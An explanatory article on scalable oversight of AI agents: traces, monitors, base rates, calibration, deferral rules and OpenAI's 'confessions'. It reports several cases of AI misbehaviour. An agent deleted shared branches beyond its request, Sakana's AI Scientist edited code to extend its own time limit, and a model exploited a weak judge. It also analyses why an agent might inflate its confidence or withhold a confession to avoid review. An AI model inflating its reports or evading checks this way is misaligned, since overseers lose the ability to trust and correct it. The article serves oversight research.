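# Scalable oversight in practice: how people check what AI systems do

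## What it means to oversee an AI system, and why it gets harder with scale

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that do more work, or harder work, than people can check for themselves. Researchers introduced the phrase in 2016 to describe a problem in training machine-learning systems. It now also covers their use, because companies let AI systems write software, edit files and send messages while nobody watches each step. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). People remain responsible for that code, so they need a way to check whether it does what they wanted.

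Definitions of oversight usually list activities. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Such definitions don't specify how well people must do these things. Under a stricter definition, people oversee an AI system only if they know enough about what it does, early enough and with enough control, to correct it. Someone who clicks "approve" on commands they can't understand is not overseeing the system in this sense. Oversight is scalable if its quality holds up when the system does more work, or harder work, without a matching rise in human effort.

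### An agent and its trace

Suppose a developer's website saves a small session file for every visitor who logs in. The folder that holds these files has filled up, so the developer tells a coding agent to clean up the old ones.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness and an environment, working under authority delegated by a person or institution. The language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software that offers the model a set of tools and runs the ones the model selects. A tool call is model output that names an operation and its details, such as "list the files in this folder". The harness runs the operation in the environment (here, the developer's server) and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next call. A file is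 deleted only when the harness runs the deletion, so the harness is a natural place to put a block.

The trace is the record of all this: messages, stated reasoning, tool calls and their results. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a page of its developer documentation, describes it as an end-to-end log. In the clean-up example, the trace might show a listing of 412 files, reasoning that anything untouched for thirty days counts as old, one deletion command, and a closing message that 380 old session files are gone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, separates the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Likewise, the clean-up agent could report success even though thirty of the deleted files belonged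 to visitors who had ticked "keep me signed in".

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, draws on the company's internal log of incidents with its coding agent. In one incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic classifies such cases as overeagerness. The agent works toward the user's goal but goes further than the user would have allowed, so someone reading the trace would find no hostile reasoning.

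A monitor is a person or program that reads an agent's actions or traces and flags some of them. Here, a monitor would have needed to notice that "old branches" did not clearly include shared branches.

### Before, during and after the run

The developer has three chances to catch the mistake about session files. They differ in what a person can know and can still change.

Before the run, the developer can confine the agent to one folder, or let it move files to an archive but not delete them. The developer can also ask for a plan, and if it includes a line like "delete everything older than thirty days", can catch the bad guess before any files are deleted. People do seem to read plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of requests to permit a single action. Part of that gap exists because most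 single requests are for routine commands that should be approved.

During the run, the agent can pause and ask before the deletion, or the developer can watch and interrupt. This is the last chance to catch the error before it does harm, but frequent requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. After the run, the developer has all the evidence and can compare the folder with the instruction and read the trace, but can restore only the files that were backed up. An audit is a planned examination of this kind, usually of a sample of runs and often by someone other than the operator. For example, a colleague might review fifty of last month's clean-up runs.

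Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that letting an agent run alone shifts the work of checking to the permissions someone sets beforehand, the checkpoints during the run and the repairs afterwards. They reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agent systems and found traces or similar monitoring records clearly visible in 37 of them, the placement of checkpoints in 6 and means of recovery in 2. These public sources cover watching agents far better than stopping them or undoing what they did, though controls may exist that nobody has described publicly.

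### Four conditions

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh give four conditions for a person at one of these points to actually oversee an AI system. The person must have adequate knowledge of the system, observe its actions sufficiently, have meaningful control over its behaviour and intervene in time when it fails.

Knowledge covers what the agent can do and how it tends to go wrong. A developer who knows that agents fill gaps in instructions will define a vague word such as "old" before starting.

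Observing an AI system means seeing its steps and being able to interpret them, which depends on how much there is to read as much as on access. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer the question, and their log was 7,230 words long. The full log was available, but few people would read that much to check the names of two cities.

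Controlling an AI system means being able to set limits that hold, and a limit is not reliable if the system can rewrite it. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research, with a time limit on each experiment. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to extend it by editing the code.

Intervention means stopping, redirecting or undoing what the agent does, and it depends on the other three conditions. A pause button is of little use to a developer who can't tell that the agent has picked the wrong files, or who finds out a minute after the deletion. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders most often provided intervention, sometimes provided control, and neglected knowledge and observation. They suggest this is because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done. Their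 fieldwork centred on a computational biology laboratory, so it is uncertain how widely the pattern holds, but the dependence among the four conditions does not rest on the sample.

### Where the term comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed scalable oversight, called "scalable supervision" in the abstract, among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot that learns from a reward, a score for how well it has done. The robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but set cellphones aside. Its designers can check this by asking people in the office whether they have lost anything, but can't do so after every practice run.

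The designers would like to reward the robot roughly according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has that much time for each training example. Training therefore has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that learns only from visible dirt can score well by hiding the mess under a rug. Amodei and colleagues proposed using a "limited oversight budget" more efficiently by combining a few slow evaluations with many quick ones and having the system learn when the quick ones are reliable. In one variant, the agent requests the slow evaluation in the cases where it would learn the most.

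This problem can arise even when the robot is no smarter than its owners. Anyone can tell a phone from a wrapper, but people run short of time to check. In a passage on letting robots explore, the 2016 paper mentions agents that take too many actions for people to check, or take them too fast for people to judge. The developer with the coding agent is now in roughly that position.

### Two problems under one name

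Later authors changed the meaning of "scalable oversight". Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) both credit the 2016 paper with a question about systems whose capabilities may exceed those of their human evaluators, but that paper did not frame the problem that way. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, uses the term even more narrowly, for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes two difficulties: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well.

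Some AI actions are easy enough for people to judge but too numerous to check one by one, while others are too hard for people to judge at all. These problems call for different remedies. Adding reviewers can help with the first, but it doesn't help with the second if the new reviewers have the same abilities as the old ones. Proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, aim largely at the second problem.

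The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris made this distinction in 2024, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, and argued that most discussion focused on the second case although the first was more central. He reasoned that the early AI systems capable of transforming the world may not be much smarter than people. A project that spent its entire budget on examining one of their actions would probably understand that action, but there are many actions to examine, so each gets only a small share of the budget. When a reader asked what understanding an action would involve, the answer was that the reviewer need only know enough to tell how good the proposed solution is, not what the best one would be. Shlegeris also granted that the distinction disappears at the extreme. If judging one action would cost more than the whole project, it hardly matters whether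 unlimited money would have helped.

The second problem is hard to study because someone has to know the right answers to score the experiment. Bowman and colleagues addressed this with "sandwiching", a design that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed. The experimenters pick a task at which the model does better than ordinary people and worse than experts. Ordinary participants then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts, or in this case an answer key, are used only at the end to check the answers. The tasks were specialist exam questions and questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. People who chatted with an unreliable model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

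The result is encouraging, but the study was small. Four people per task answered 100 questions each, after the researchers excluded one participant per task who had done far better than the rest unaided. An expert, or a reader with half an hour, could have answered these questions, so the experiment only simulates the second problem, using examples of the first.

For today's agents, the first problem looks more pressing. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. This evidence is only suggestive, because there might be fewer comments if the code is better or if review happens elsewhere. The session files are entirely an example of the first problem, since any competent colleague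 could find out whether a given file is still in use.

### Quality, cost and the arithmetic of rare events

Say the developer's company has agents that take 10,000 actions a week. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes about 83 hours, or two working weeks for one person. Five seconds each would bring that down to 14 hours, but in five seconds a reviewer can do little more than read the command. Finding out whether some other program still needs the files might take five minutes, and at that rate reviewing the week's actions would take 833 hours.

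The quality of a reviewer's judgement depends on the time spent on each action, and the company's review budget determines how much time that is. Methods for the first problem try to reduce the time needed for a given quality of judgement. If the screen showed, beside each proposed deletion, which programs had opened the file that week, the five-minute check might take thirty seconds. Shlegeris adds that oversight can fall short in throughput, with too few checks for the money, or in latency, with verdicts that arrive too late. Waiting for each verdict leaves the agent idle, but if it doesn't wait, it will have deleted the files before the verdict arrives. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the cost of effective oversight can undermine the reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own.

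The obvious way to save reviewers' time is to have a monitoring program read every action and pass a selection to people. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. It catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions, but it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The reviewer receives about 109 flagged actions, of which 9, or roughly 8%, are harmful.

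Recall is the share of real problems that the monitor flags, here 90%. Precision is the share of its flags that are real problems, here 8%. The base rate is how common the problem is, here 1 in 1,000. Precision is lower than many people would expect from a monitor that is right about 99% of harmless actions, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. The 1% of harmless actions that it wrongly flags therefore outnumber the 90% of harmful actions that it catches.

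Even so, the monitor cuts review time from 83 hours to 55 minutes, at 30 seconds for each of the 109 flags. The company would have time to spend five minutes on each flag. But the monitor misses the tenth harmful action, so no person ever sees it.

A monitor's settings strongly affect its error rates. Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent has a fast filter, which errs toward blocking, and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real overeager actions. The table applies these rates to the example, using an assumed number of harmful actions throughout. The miss rates are rough estimates because they come from only 52 cases.

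| Monitor | Harmful actions in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 1% false alarms | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Same monitor | 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Same monitor | 1 | 0.9 on average | 100 | 0.9% |
| Anthropic, fast filter only | 10 | 9.3 on average | 849 | 1% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 10 | 8.3 on average | 40 | 17% |

The first three rows use the same monitor and change only the base rate, yet precision ranges from under 1% to almost 50%. Precision on a test set full of attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use, where serious trouble may be much rarer than 1 in 1,000. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system,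 and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, ten million harmless runs would have produced 100,000 alerts.

Each false alarm also uses up attention that the reviewer may need for a real one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and concludes that the second gives more oversight but a worse outcome. This conclusion comes from a model of a reviewer who tires, and the paper does not test it on people.

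## Uncertainty that a system reports about itself

A monitor has to read every action to find the few that need human review. Reviewing would take less work if the agent marked those actions itself. The agent that cleans up session files could attach a confidence figure to each proposed deletion, and the developer would check only the deletions whose figure fell below some cutoff. How well this works depends on whether the figure is accurate and whether the developer knows more than the agent about the files.

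### Calibration

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence should be true. To measure calibration, testers collect claims they can check and sort them into bins by confidence. In each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of claims that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of claims in each bin.

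Suppose an agent makes 100 claims that a file is safe to delete. It gives 90% confidence to 50 of them, of which 40 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 50, of which 30 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is their average, 5 points. Another agent gives 70% confidence to every claim and is right 70 times in 100. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence figures don't help anyone choose which files to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, therefore recommends reporting two more measures alongside calibration error.

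The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The agent with two confidence levels scores 0.205 and the agent that always reports 70% scores 0.210, so the less calibrated but more informative agent does slightly better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.62 for the agent with two levels and 0.5, the same as a coin toss, for the constant one.

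If the developer has time to check only twenty files, the method needs to rank the files correctly by how doubtful they are. To decide whether a check is worth doing, the developer needs accurate probabilities. A method can do well at one and badly at the other. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that are well calibrated across many questions but struggle to separate right from wrong lines of reasoning on a single question.

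### Missing facts and unclear requests

The clean-up agent may lack a fact, such as whether a backup program still reads the folder. It may also have every fact about the files and still be unable to tell what the developer meant by "old". Statisticians call uncertainty "epistemic" if more knowledge would reduce it, and "aleatoric" if it comes from noise or ambiguity in the task itself. Lin and colleagues classify unclear requests as aleatoric.

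The two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. If the agent is unsure about the backup program, it can look up the program's settings or hand the decision to someone who knows them. Asking the developer doesn't help if the developer doesn't know either. But the agent needs to ask a clarifying question when it is unsure what the developer had in mind, because it can't find that out by searching the server. People can't tell which remedy fits from a report of "60% confident".

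An agent can also be confident and correct about the wrong question. It may be 99% sure that nobody has touched a file for thirty days, and be right, when the developer meant files whose login has expired. An agent's tools may be faulty too. If a folder listing is out of date, examining the model will not reveal this, but running the command again might.

### Token probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence

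A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities give the measure of uncertainty that takes the least compute, since it needs only one run. If a command consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the probability of the whole command is their product, 0.68. Long commands get low products just because they are long, so many researchers use perplexity, which averages over the tokens. High perplexity means that the model gave its output a low probability per token. These calculations are possible only where the model's provider makes the probabilities available.

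Token probabilities depend on wording, but the user cares about meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" compete for probability although they are the same answer. An alternative is to ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and group the answers by meaning. Eight matching answers suggest more certainty than answers split into five groups. "Semantic entropy" measures this spread. This method takes ten runs instead of one, and it is harder to apply to actions, because two commands may be worded differently and delete the same files, or differ by one character and delete different folders.

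The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works with any model and adds one line of output. Lin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when prompted suitably. The same study found that training on human feedback, which makes models more useful as assistants, could make these reports less reliable and more overconfident.

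### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set the cutoff, which none of these figures determines. Suppose the developer has 99 past requests with a recorded right action, and wants the agent's shortlist of actions to include the right one 90% of the time. For each past request, the developer notes the probability that the model gave to the right action, then sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest. The 90th becomes the cutoff. In general, with n past cases and a permitted miss rate α, the cutoff is the probability at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

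Suppose the cutoff probability is 0.15. For a new request, the shortlist is every action the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. The agent goes ahead if the shortlist has only one action and asks a person if it has several. KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots, uses this principle to decide when to ask people for help.

The shortlist is guaranteed to contain the right action at least 90% of the time, however badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. A poor model produces longer shortlists and more questions. But the guarantee assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The 90% is also an average over all cases. If five sixths of requests are easy and the shortlist contains the right action for 98% of those, the average is still 90% when it contains the right action for only half of the hard ones.

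The assumption of exchangeability is hard to meet for an agent's steps, because each step depends on the ones before it. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, avoid part of this problem by treating a whole run as one case. In their system, a small model runs on a local device and passes doubtful steps to a larger model. Using a related statistical method, they test candidate thresholds on past runs and keep those that meet both a minimum success rate and a maximum share of steps passed on. With their settings, the chosen threshold meets both limits with at least 90% probability, provided future runs come from the same distribution as the past ones, a condition that a new type of task breaks.

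If no threshold passes the tests, the system sends nothing to the larger model, which protects the budget for that model. A developer who wants oversight would presumably do the opposite and have the agent ask every time.

### When to hand over a decision

The classic rule for abstaining comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on errors in automatic recognition. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and a fixed amount d for declining to answer. The system should answer only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − d. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the cutoff is 80%, so a system that is 70% likely to be right should decline.

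Chow's rule treats the cost of declining as fixed. When an agent defers to a person, though, the person may also be wrong. Research on "learning to defer" adds this to the calculation. For a case x with right answer y, let f(x) be the system's answer, m(x) the person's answer, ℓ the loss from a mistake and c the cost of asking. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to choose f and r so as to minimise the average of

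(1 − r(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y) + r(x) · (ℓ(m(x), y) + c)

The system should defer whenever its expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the loss from asking. The table shows the result for four cases, counting a mistake as a loss of 1 and asking as a loss of 0.1.

| System right | Person right | Loss if the system acts | Loss if it asks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 0.30 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 | Ask |
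| 70% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 | Act |
| 85% | 99% | 0.15 | 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 | Ask |
| 55% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 | Act |

The system is equally uncertain in the top two rows, yet it should ask one person and not the other. In the bottom two rows, it should ask in the case where it is more certain. So uncertainty alone can't determine when to defer. The cost of asking also changes as reviewers tire. "Act" in the table means only that acting is better than asking. If the developer can leave the files in place for another day at a cost of 0.05, that is better than acting or asking.

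Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, study how an agent can ask for help as rarely as possible while limiting how often it acts alone when help would have improved the result. They prove that the best policy is to ask when the probability that help would improve the result exceeds a threshold. In tests on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics, their method asked for help much less often than the same model did when it decided for itself, with a similar or lower rate of missed opportunities for useful help.

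For tasks with a checkable final answer, the suggested measure counts help as valuable only when it turns a wrong answer into a right one. This can mislead when the helper is weak. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time always overrules a system that is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The person would correct a mistake in 18% of cases and introduce one in 28%. The measure ignores the introduced mistakes, so it suits helpers who rarely make things worse.

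Timing also matters, because asking achieves nothing after a deletion with no backup, however likely it is that the agent made a mistake. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents need to estimate how much each kind of intervention would help at that moment, which can't be worked out from the risk of failure alone.

### How well agents predict their own success

Lin and colleagues also tested how accurate agents' stated confidence is over a run. In one experiment, an agent based on the open model Qwen2.5-32B looked up answers to 300 questions, taking at most six steps per question. At each step it estimated the probability that its final answer would be right. Its average estimate was 17 percentage points below the actual success rate at step one and 32 points above it by step six. Averaging over all the steps hid much of this error, because the early underestimates and late overestimates partly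 cancelled out.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, answered more of the same questions correctly (72% against 66%), but it was overconfident at every step. Its calibration error was about twice as large (0.25 against 0.125).

Longer runs came from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has up to 50 steps to carry out chores by typing commands. The researchers compared the agents' forecasts with a formula that saw only the step number. The formula was better at ranking runs that would succeed above runs that would fail. Its AUROC was 0.76 for runs by the small model Qwen3.5-9B, against 0.53 for the model's own forecasts. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 0.77 and 0.29. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the model tended to report higher confidence in runs that failed. The formula does well because successful runs end early, so a run that is still going at step 45 will probably fail.

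Recalibration, which adjusts confidence figures to match past results, brought the Llama forecasts' calibration error almost to zero, but only by turning nearly every forecast into the same number, the average success rate. This left the forecasts useless for the same reason as those of the agent that reports 70% confidence for every file.

ALFWorld has a built-in planner that shows whether each step brings the goal closer, so the researchers could find the first wrong step in each run. It came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. At that step, both models' confidence in the action averaged around 85%. Only 10% of these runs succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama, although in about six in ten the agent got back to where it had been before the error. Some of these failures therefore reflect the 50-step limit, since undoing a mistake uses up steps. The researchers tested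 only small open models on these long runs and ran Gemini only on the short task, so the results don't show how a leading model would do over 50 steps.

Even correct confidence figures for each step aren't enough to determine how likely a whole run is to succeed. If an agent is 95% likely to get each of ten steps right, and the errors are independent, the whole run succeeds about 60% of the time. But errors in a run are often related. If two steps each succeed half the time, both succeed 25% of the time if they are independent, 50% if they always succeed together, and never if one succeeds only when the other fails.

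### ReDAct

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral between two models. A small, cheap model proposes each action. If the action's perplexity is above a threshold, a large model chooses the action instead. The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice runs, aiming for an average of five calls to the large model per run, then tested it on 400 household tasks from ALFWorld.

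| How the agent chose its actions | Tasks completed | Cost of running the models |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only (Qwen3-80B) | 68% | $9 |
| Large model (GPT-5.2) on randomly chosen steps | 77% | $14 |
| Large model on high-perplexity steps | 81% | $16 |
| Large model only | 78% | $45 |

With perplexity as the signal, the agent called the large model on about 15% of steps and did as well as the large model alone (the difference between 81% and 78% is small enough to be chance), at roughly a third of the cost. However, most of the improvement over the small model came from consulting the large model at all. Calling it on randomly chosen steps added 9 points, and using perplexity to choose the steps added about 4 more. On MiniGrid, a simple maze with a key and a locked door, the small model scored 86%, random deferral 93%, deferral by perplexity 95% and the large model alone 99%.

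Perplexity also tended to rise late in the household tasks. In runs that were going badly, the small model became less certain as it moved further from a good path. That may still be early enough to intervene in a simulated household, but on a server the deletion may happen before the uncertainty rises.

The results are less informative about deferring to people than to a large model. If the developer's agents deferred on 15% of their 10,000 weekly actions, a large model could answer the 1,500 questions for a few dollars without getting tired. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than twelve hours a week.

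### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A system can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often models do this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals, so it shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't give the right answer.

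In autumn 2026, this rate varied widely among leading models. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. The two OpenAI figures come from an older version of the test. They are not strictly comparable with the 4% because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

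A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy on the test, 79%, and the best net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These figures imply that about 12% of its responses were wrong and 9% were refusals or partial answers, so wrong answers made up more than half of the responses that weren't correct.

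An imaginary model that answers 50% of questions correctly and 2% wrongly, and declines the rest, would have a hallucination rate of 4% and a net score of 48. Fable 5.2 is better than this cautious model if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm, the cautious model leads by 40 points to 19. The relevant figure for someone who has to check the answers is the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which is about 13% for Fable 5.2 (ignoring partial answers) and 4% for the cautious model.

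Models guess partly because some training data reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty, as OpenAI found in its own research. If a wrong answer scores no worse than a refusal, guessing can only raise the score. Giving agents a search engine solves some of this, but a model with a wrong assumption may search for the wrong thing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", a standard for connecting AI models to tools. A model might search for "Multi Client Persistence" when the letters stand for "Model Context Protocol".

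### Confessions

Besides reporting how confident it is that an answer is right, a system can report whether it followed its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce such a report, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgements.

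In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

The method depends on rewarding the main answer and the confession separately during training. The main answer's reward is based on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The confession's reward is based only on honesty and does not affect the main answer's reward. A model that cheated on the task therefore loses no reward by reporting it. In a later post that Willison (2026) quotes, four OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can collect a reward for turning themselves in and also keep the proceeds.

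In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to report it in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that went unreported is higher, at about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of the cases and 44% if it did so in a tenth. OpenAI says almost all of the failures to report came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake.

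The researchers also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. During training, the model increasingly exploited the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account with evidence is easier to produce than a convincing false one. The experiments were small, and OpenAI describes them as a proof of concept.

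### Confident errors

Suppose the clean-up agent assumes that every file untouched for thirty days has expired, and nothing in its training or the folder suggests otherwise. The deletion command has low perplexity, and ten repeated runs produce the same command because each relies on the same assumption. The agent reports 97% confidence, and its confession lists no violation because it interpreted the instruction as asking for these deletions. Adding a second agent from the same company may not help if its training led to the same assumption.

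Farzaneh and Simeone found that a model sometimes chooses a wrong action early and then becomes more confident in it as it reasons, until its uncertainty falls below the level that would trigger deferral. Their system stops the reasoning once the choice of action is stable and measures the uncertainty then.

Calibration doesn't remove confident errors. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives 99% confidence to each of 10,000 actions, 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer can use the confidence figures to estimate how many actions are wrong, but not to identify which ones.

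To find such errors, someone has to check cases that look safe. Kiyani and colleagues' method therefore requests help at random in a small share of the cases below its threshold. Without these requests, it could not detect that help would have been useful in those cases. If the developer checks a random 5% of 1,000 confident deletions and one in ten deletions is wrong, about five of the 50 checks will reveal an error. That is enough to show that the confidence figures are too high, but it leaves about 95 other mistakes undiscovered.

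### Reasons to misreport

Training can also reward a system for reporting more confidence than its record supports. The Brier score by itself instead rewards a system for reporting its true probability of being right. If that probability is p and the system reports c, its expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest, and therefore best, when c equals p.

The system may also gain from high reports, for example because users give better ratings to agents that interrupt them less. If this gain is b times c, the best report becomes p + b/2. With a true probability of 70% and b at 0.2, the best report is 80%, which is just high enough to avoid review under a rule that sends everything below 80% to a person. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the agent is scored on both its confidence and how seldom it asks, and the same number affects both.

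Confessions address this by rewarding the report separately. The separation holds within training, but OpenAI also proposes using confessions to monitor deployed models, where developers would presumably respond to a report of cheating by correcting the model or restricting its use. A system that pursued some aim over a longer period and could foresee that response would have a reason not to confess, and the training reward doesn't remove that reason.

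OpenAI's results don't settle whether confessions would work on such a system. The tests included tasks meant to provoke scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. But if nearly all the misses came from confusion, the models rarely tried to hide something in the confession, so the tests offer little evidence about how often such attempts would succeed. With the session files, the developer can check the agent's report against the website's login records, as long as the agent has no permission to edit them.

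## When a system should stop and ask

When an agent reports a confidence figure, the developer still has to decide what to do about it. An uncertain agent can also stop and ask before it acts. But every question takes the developer's time, so the agent needs a way to tell which ones are worth asking.

### Clarification, deferral and permission

Suppose the developer has written only "clear out this folder", and the clean-up agent's folder holds a cache of ready-made pages as well as the session files. The website can rebuild the cache by itself, but visitors whose session files are deleted have to log in again.

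An agent helping a developer delete files could ask, "Do you want the session files deleted too, or only the cache?" This is clarification, because the agent asks for missing information and keeps the task. The agent defers if it tells the developer that it can't judge which files are safe to delete and leaves the choice to them. A request for permission comes later, when the agent has chosen a command and asks whether to run it.

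The clarifying question makes the developer think briefly about the session files. Someone who sees only a deletion command and a "yes" button may approve the command without noticing that it would delete those files. Deferral protects the files but leaves the developer with work they wanted to hand off. Clarification is usually the least burdensome of these options if the agent can identify what information is missing and the developer knows the answer.

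### The value of a question

The value of a question is the drop in expected loss that its answer brings. Let L(a, g) be the loss if the agent takes action a and the developer's real goal is g. Without asking, the agent can do no better than the action with the lowest average loss over all the goals the developer might have. After an answer, it can choose again with revised probabilities. The value of the question is therefore

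min_a E[L(a, g)] − E_answer[ min_a E[L(a, g) | answer] ]

where E stands for an average and min_a for the lowest value among the available actions. The agent should ask if this value is greater than the cost of asking. If it would do the same thing whatever the answer, the question is worth nothing.

In the folder example, suppose deleting too much carries a loss of 100, because visitors lose their logins. Deleting too little carries a loss of 5, because the developer has to send a second request, and asking carries a loss of 2. The developer's answer tells the agent what to delete, so the expected loss from deleting is then zero. The value of the answer therefore equals the expected loss of the best action without it. The table also gives the agent's uncertainty in bits, where an even chance between two goals is 1 bit.

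| Chance that the developer wants everything deleted | Expected loss if the agent deletes the cache only | Expected loss if it deletes everything | Value of asking | Uncertainty (bits) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 80 | 1 | 0.72 | Delete the cache only |
| 50% | 2.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | Ask |
| 80% | 4 | 20 | 4 | 0.72 | Ask |
| 95% | 4.75 | 5 | 4.75 | 0.29 | Ask |
| 99% | 4.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | Delete everything |

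At 20%, the agent should delete only the cache, without asking, because the expected loss is 1, compared with 2 for asking. Between 40% and 98%, it should ask, because deleting only the cache has an expected loss of more than 2. Above 98%, deleting everything has a lower expected loss than asking.

The agent should ask at 80% but not at 20%, even though it is equally unsure at both. Asking is most useful at about 95%, where the agent is fairly sure of the answer. Whether to ask depends on the expected loss from the best available action, which is low at 20%. Changing the available actions can therefore remove the need to ask. If the agent could move the session files to an archive, reducing the loss from removing too much from 100 to 3, the best action would never have an expected loss above 1.9, and the agent would never need to ask.

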